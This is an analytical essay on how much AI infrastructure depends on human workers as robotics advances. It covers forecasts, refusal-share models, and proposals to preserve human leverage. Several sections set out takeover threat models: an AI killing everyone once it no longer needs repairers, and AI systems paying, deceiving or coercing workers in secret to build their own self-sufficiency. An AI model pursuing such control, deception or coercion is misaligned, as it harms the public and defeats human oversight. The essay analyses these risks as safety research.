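Lee and Cotra both said what they would watch over the next two or three years. Lee treats humanoid robots as an early warning. If they become numerous, cheap and easy to repair, he would move towards Cotra's view, even if their hands were poor. If specialised robots improve quickly but hardly anyone buys humanoids, he would conclude that people will keep doing the last 1%. Cotra would watch for any kind of automation that takes over tasks in the stack. If general-purpose robotics made no progress, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

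| What to watch | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Use of humanoids | Large repeat orders from factories and warehouses | Most sales for shows, research and reception desks |
| Durability | Robots that work for years with cheap repairs | Frequent returns to the manufacturer |
| Hands | Steady improvement on tasks such as dense cabling | Good demonstrations but little reliable work |
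| Unfamiliar repairs | AI that solves new faults in a working fab | AI that still needs a specialist for each new fault |
| Staff in the stack | Fewer people per fab and data centre, including repairers | Fewer routine workers but as many repairers |

So far, the rise in robot shipments fits Cotra's forecast better than the robots' uses do. According to IT之家, most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that serve or guide people in places such as theme parks and shops. Factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, though Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

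Even good data might not show when AI had become self-sufficient. Planned Obsolescence predicts an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. An owner could test this by sending everyone home from a working fab for a few months and supplying no outside parts or help. That would be a much harder test than Microsoft's trial of sealed underwater servers, which did not have to make their own replacements.

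## Arguments about leverage when fewer people are needed

If AI production goes from employing millions of people to running by itself, there may be a period in between when machines do nearly all the work and a few people do the rest. Those few could have more power over AI than any workforce has today, or almost none. Much depends on how many others could do their jobs and on who wants the machines to keep running.

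### Why an AI might spare the people who maintain it

The argument by AI Impacts that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone rests on five premises:

1. The AI has long-term goals, so it wants to keep running.
2. Its chips, power supply and cooling wear out.
3. People do some of the repair and replacement work, and machines can't yet take over.
4. If everyone died, the AI couldn't learn that work before its hardware failed.
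5. The AI knows this, or at least isn't sure enough of its own skills to take the risk.

If all five are true, the AI has a strong reason not to kill everyone.

The first premise could be false, since some murderers also kill themselves. AI Impacts considers an AI that would do the same a real danger, but a smaller one than an AI that kills to gain power.

Better robots alone would not be enough to weaken the third premise. Most people have good hands but still need a long time to learn a skilled repair, and an AI with good robot hands might too. People would probably notice if it practised first, but they might also give it a chance to practise, for example by asking it to design self-replicating space probes, a request AI Impacts calls obviously dangerous.

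The premise about time is the weakest, because an AI with no customers could run on very little hardware. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 log, about 9% of GPUs a year, 1% of today's GPUs would still have had no fault after 50 years. If the AI could use only eight-GPU servers with no failed GPUs, 1% would be left after about six years. Chips not yet installed would add to the supply. Electricity would run out much sooner, when the backup generators used up their fuel. But an AI that controlled a few sites with solar panels, batteries and some working robots might have years to learn the remaining work. So the argument is strong now, while AI controls few useful robots, but it could become unreliable well before AI is self-sufficient.

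The last premise makes human safety depend on the AI's judgement. An overconfident AI could kill everyone and then shut down a month later, when the first important pump broke.

### Control could come before independence

An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but no particular reason to leave them in charge. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while relying on people for important physical tasks. She adds that these systems could manipulate or coerce people, perhaps in secret, into building the infrastructure that would make the AIs self-sufficient. She therefore thinks it would be a mistake to wait until AI is self-sufficient to put safety measures in place.

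An AI, or a person using one, could get people to do the work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Paid workers might never learn who was behind the company that employed them. Deceiving workers may not take much effort, because a technician who replaces a faulty cable can't see what the server is computing. Threats are less suited to skilled repairs, because a frightened engineer can do a job badly on purpose and an overseer who doesn't understand the machine may not notice.

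All three get easier as the number of people falls. AI Impacts' point that an AI would struggle to win over so many people in so many countries holds only while the number is in the millions. In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra says the danger changes once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small number of willing or coerced workers could then be enough. Ten million workers are about one in 800 people worldwide, while a thousand are about one in 8 million. Almost any cause could find one supporter in 8 million people, although the supporters would also need the right skills.

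A point Lee makes in the same conversation suggests the stage with a thousand workers might be short. If AI needed only a thousand human bodies, he says, it could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Replacing one robot a week in each of a thousand posts would take 52,000 robots a year, roughly the number the world is making in 2026. But this works only for jobs that a poor robot can do for a week. More robots won't help if the last thousand people are there because they know how to align the mirrors in an EUV machine.

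### Rulers and owners who need the public less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel argument about governments and companies rather than AI systems. It says that people influence the economy and the state by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because neither works without them. States have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which gave even harsh governments a reason to educate people and grant them some rights. If AI supplies the labour and the tax revenue, that reason disappears, and voting and striking may become less effective too.

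Kulveit and colleagues pay particular attention to soldiers and police, whom a government can't antagonise too much because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters, and a leader planning a coup would need fewer accomplices. That leader would also be taking a risk, because a smaller chain of command would have fewer people to notice or stop an AI that began to act for itself.

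Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. Drago and Laine compare a future AI economy to countries that live on oil or minerals and have little financial reason to invest in their citizens. They expect physical work to keep earning people some money for a while, because someone has to get the oil out of the ground, but less as robots improve.

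Oil countries vary more than this argument might suggest. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per head a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Drago and Laine take the comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that Oman's rulers were generous because they feared revolt. Resource income made the Omani government less dependent on its people's work, but the people could still threaten it.

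Military technology has previously changed how many people rulers need. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies, so power spread to more people, and Drago and Laine report that economic inequality also fell. AI could resemble bronze if a few owners control it, or iron if most people can use it, and much of what they propose is meant to make AI widely usable.

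Both works are about the whole public, most of whom do not work on chips or power plants. If AI can do office work years before robots can do repairs, governments could stop needing most people's taxes while the stack still needed millions of technicians, builders and miners. Much of the public's economic leverage would then pass to those workers. They would have no obligation to use it for anyone else, and an owner rich from AI could afford to pay them extremely well to keep them from doing so.

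### Ownership, votes, law and revolt

People get influence from owning shares, homes and pensions as well as from working, and someone with a stake in AI companies could live well without a job. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people comfortable, but they cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with a great deal of capital and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also need a state that will enforce their property rights. Many people own very little and would have to rely on redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend on the government for their income, giving it leverage over them.

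Votes and law have a better record. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known success, was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil. Its government still needs people to pay other taxes, teach in schools and serve in the army. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large source of income that needs few workers, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if the state needed hardly anyone. No country has been in that position, and the evidence can't settle whether laws and elections would be enough on their own.

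Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats people as onlookers. He says it describes only feedback loops that make things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening and organise against it. He mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the later attacks on threshing machines, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly for rules on AI. He also expects the effects to differ between countries, and suggests that the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States.

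His examples show that people would probably resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would work. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Drago and Laine also doubt that people living under an AI-powered dictatorship could take the Omani route. A regime that makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and better surveillance and cheap armed drones might remove the threat.

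Timing makes the two positions easier to reconcile. People who organise while governments and companies still need them could win rights that last after that need ends. The longer they wait, the more they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

### The critical refusal share as automation proceeds

A simple model shows what could happen to leverage inside the stack. Suppose M people are qualified for a job and the system needs k of them. It stops when fewer than k are willing to work, so the critical refusal share is about

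1 − k/M.

The numbers in this table are an illustration, not an estimate for any real workforce.

| Stage | Qualified (M) | Needed (k) | Critical refusal share | Refusals needed to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 10,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 2,001 |
| Half the stages automated | 10,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 6,001 |
| Almost full automation | 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 9,901 |
| Almost full automation, and the pool has shrunk | 150 | 100 | 33% | 51 |

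Automation at first weakens workers' power to stop the system by refusing to work. When 99% of 10,000 jobs are automated, nearly all 10,000 qualified people would have to refuse, because the owner could replace any of the 100 remaining workers with one of the 9,900 who used to do the work. But few people train for a trade with 100 jobs, and those who have left it retire or lose their skills. Once only 150 qualified people remain, 51 of them can stop the system by refusing, because that leaves 99 people for 100 jobs.

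How long the weak period lasts depends on how fast skills disappear. Suppose the owner keeps 120 people in practice and dismisses 9,880, and half of those still able to return lose that ability every two years. The refusal share would still be 96% after four years and 77% after ten. The pool would take nearly 17 years to shrink to 150. A new generation of machines could shrink it much faster if only the people on the payroll learned to repair them.

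The situation in the last row may also never occur, because a small group gets a veto only if the last few jobs still need people after everyone else has forgotten how to do them. If robots take over the remaining 100 jobs while thousands of former workers still know the trade, k falls to zero before M gets small, and the workers' leverage just declines to zero.

### Agreement, money and loyalty

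The model counts refusals but doesn't include their probability. Suppose each qualified person independently has a 30% chance of refusing. In the first row of the table, about 3,000 of the 10,000 would refuse, and the system would almost certainly stop. In the third row, it would almost certainly keep running. In the last row, about 45 of the 150 would refuse on average, six fewer than the 51 needed to stop the system, and the chance of at least 51 refusing would be about one in six. If each person had a 40% chance of refusing, that chance would rise to about 94%.

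So a small group's veto is less dependable than a large workforce's, even when its critical refusal share is only moderately higher. But people don't decide independently. Technicians who work together may all refuse or all stay, depending on what the most respected of them does, which makes the outcome harder to predict for both the owner and anyone relying on the technicians.

A group of 150 people can talk to each other more easily than a group of 10,000, but if the 150 work for 30 companies in 12 countries, they may not know who the others are.

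An owner can also buy off a small group cheaply. If 3,000 people refuse in the first row, 7,000 remain, and the owner needs another 1,000. Paying them $10 million each would cost $10 billion. If 60 refuse in the last row, the owner is only ten people short, and the same offer would cost $100 million, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building the Shackelford data centre. The technicians might hold out for more once they realised how few they were, but a large owner could probably still afford it. A small group is also easier to threaten, because watching 150 households is far easier than watching 10,000.

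The owner also chooses who the 150 are. A company that could keep one specialist in a hundred would presumably keep the ones it trusted. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that includes people who work for AI companies and infrastructure providers, because their livelihoods depend on the system's expansion. The specialists who remained would have the best-paid and most secure jobs in a shrinking trade, so they might be the least inclined to risk them.

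Each qualified outsider willing to step in raises the number of refusals needed by one. Twenty retired specialists would raise it from 51 to 71, but only if they could start in time. If the machines can run for three months without maintenance, as many servers could, the owner has three months to find those twenty people. If the machines fail within days, the owner may have to reach an agreement with the people already on site.

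### Workers with a camera and an earpiece

Even without robots, AI could also enlarge the pool of people able to do the work. Cotra asks Lee to imagine an AI population sustained by about a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces while the AI tells them what to do. Lee doubts a thousand would be enough, but he thinks the arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

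If it worked, it would do more damage to leverage than most robots. Suppose a million jobseekers could each do the technicians' work under guidance at a fifth of their speed. The owner would need 500 of them instead of 100 specialists, and the critical refusal share would be

1 − 500/1,000,000 = 99.95%.

Replacement time would also fall. The 150 specialists would lose nearly all their leverage, even though nobody had automated any of their manual work.

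Many people would probably accept such a job if it paid well. Warehouse workers already take instructions from headsets. Guided workers would also struggle to notice that something was wrong, because they wouldn't understand what they were repairing or why. They would install new network cards in a supposedly closed data centre without wondering, as an experienced engineer might, why it needed them.

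Until such guidance is tried on whole repair jobs, this is a guess. It is more plausible for replacing a server than for repairing an EUV machine. The specialists might therefore keep the leverage that rare, difficult faults give them, as long as such faults happen often enough to matter during a dispute. Also, a company that rents the AI would depend on the AI's supplier instead of on technicians.

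### Tracking how many people AI needs

Cotra suggests mapping the whole stack to find out which tasks people do, which tasks machines do, and how many people could die today without affecting the AI. She would then repeat the exercise to see how the number changes. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that an AI preparing to do without people would also be trying to become more self-sufficient, so researchers could watch for such attempts.

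Other proposals would track people's influence more broadly. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If rich countries came to depend on revenue from AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the public was losing its economic importance.

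Counting costs less than most policies and doesn't require anyone to give up a useful machine. But a single number could mislead. In the table above, the number of people needed falls to 100 and stays there, while the critical refusal share rises to 99% and then drops to 33%. A useful survey would record, for each trade, how many people the system needs, how many others could do the work, how long the machines would last without them and how long a replacement would take to train. The training time would need to be measured again whenever AI guidance improved.

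Companies might resist, because those figures would help a union decide where to strike and a rival decide whom to hire. A detailed list would also let a hostile government, a criminal or an AI identify which 150 people to bribe or threaten. Publishing only totals by trade and leaving the details with a regulator would reduce that risk, unless the threat came from the regulator's own government.

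The figures might also arrive too late to help. If k fell from 8,000 to 100 in two years, an annual survey would record the drop but leave little time to respond.

### Keeping some tasks human

Some proposals go further and would preserve the dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues discuss rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI may do by itself, along with taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. American dockworkers have won similar protections by bargaining.

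A legal requirement to employ people gives them less leverage than a technical need for them. If a reactor's licensed operators refused to work, an American owner who obeyed the law would have to shut it down. But if software could run the plant, a government that wanted the electricity could quickly suspend the rule. Such rules can restrain a law-abiding company, but they may fail when people most need a check, against a government that can change the law.

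Engineers could instead design machines that can't run without people, for example by leaving out the tools and access points that a robot would need. The machines would still need people if the law changed, but only until somebody rebuilt them. This design would also make the machines less reliable in everyday use, to protect against something that might never happen.

Wages would be the smallest drawback of employing more people. Employing 8,000 people instead of 100, at $100,000 each, would add $790 million a year, less than 1% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. The risk to workers could be a bigger drawback, because some of the jobs most worth automating are dangerous, such as working on live power lines or in radioactive parts of a nuclear plant. People also make mistakes, though experienced staff notice things that no sensor was built to detect.

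Competition is likely to be the greatest obstacle. If two countries' AI industries start out equal, and one grows by 50% a year while the other grows by 40% because it keeps people in every important process, the first will be about 40% larger after five years. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the strongest economies could be those where people had the least influence. They also expect companies to try harder to evade a rule the more it costs them. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps that would need international agreement, and they say nobody yet has a convincing plan for stopping the wider loss of influence.

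Drago and Laine prefer developing technology that makes people more productive, so that companies and governments want to keep them out of self-interest. Keeping people then carries no competitive penalty as long as a person with AI does better than AI alone. This approach would stop working once AI reached what Cotra calls supremacy, because involving people would then reduce output.

Preserving leverage can also conflict with keeping the power system running. A government that worries about accidents, epidemics or blackmail will want many spare technicians, because a large pool keeps the system going when some fall ill or walk out. But a larger pool also raises the critical refusal share. New York's grid operator wanted more qualified people than it needed for this kind of emergency, and that is hard to fault. For most of the stack, a shortage of qualified people is a more immediate danger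 than a surplus.

### Should a few people be able to switch off AI?

If only 51 technicians could stop a dangerous AI system, most people would be glad of them. But the same 51, whom nobody elected, could also stop an AI system because they wanted a bonus, because a foreign government paid them, or because they misunderstood what it was doing. In 1974, power workers used their position to help bring down Northern Ireland's government, and many people there had good reason to wish the workers lacked that power.

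Technicians who withheld repairs would also find it hard to choose whom they harmed. By the time so few people maintain so much, hospitals, banks and food suppliers may depend on the same data centres. The technicians might find it hard to carry out such a damaging threat in good conscience, and an owner who guessed this could refuse their demands.

Giving several groups a veto each makes both necessary and unjustified stops more likely. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of acting in a real emergency and a 2% chance each year of stopping the system for a bad reason. With three independent groups, any of which could stop the system, the chance of a stop in an emergency rises to about 88%, and the yearly chance of an unjustified stop rises to about 6%. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut unjustified stops to about one in 800 years, but would return the chance of acting in an emergency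 to 50%. Which arrangement is better depends on how bad a wrongful shutdown would be compared with a missed one, and people will judge that differently depending on how dangerous they think AI is.

A narrower power might be easier to defend. The law could protect workers who refuse illegal orders, and courts or elected officials could have the authority to order a shutdown, which technicians would carry out. This would leave the decision with people the public can remove, although carrying it out could still depend on the technicians. It would work well against an AI system that had escaped its owner's control, or a company that ignored a court. It would offer much less protection against a government that controlled both the courts and the AI. The technicians would then have to decide for themselves, with little legal protection and perhaps at great personal risk.
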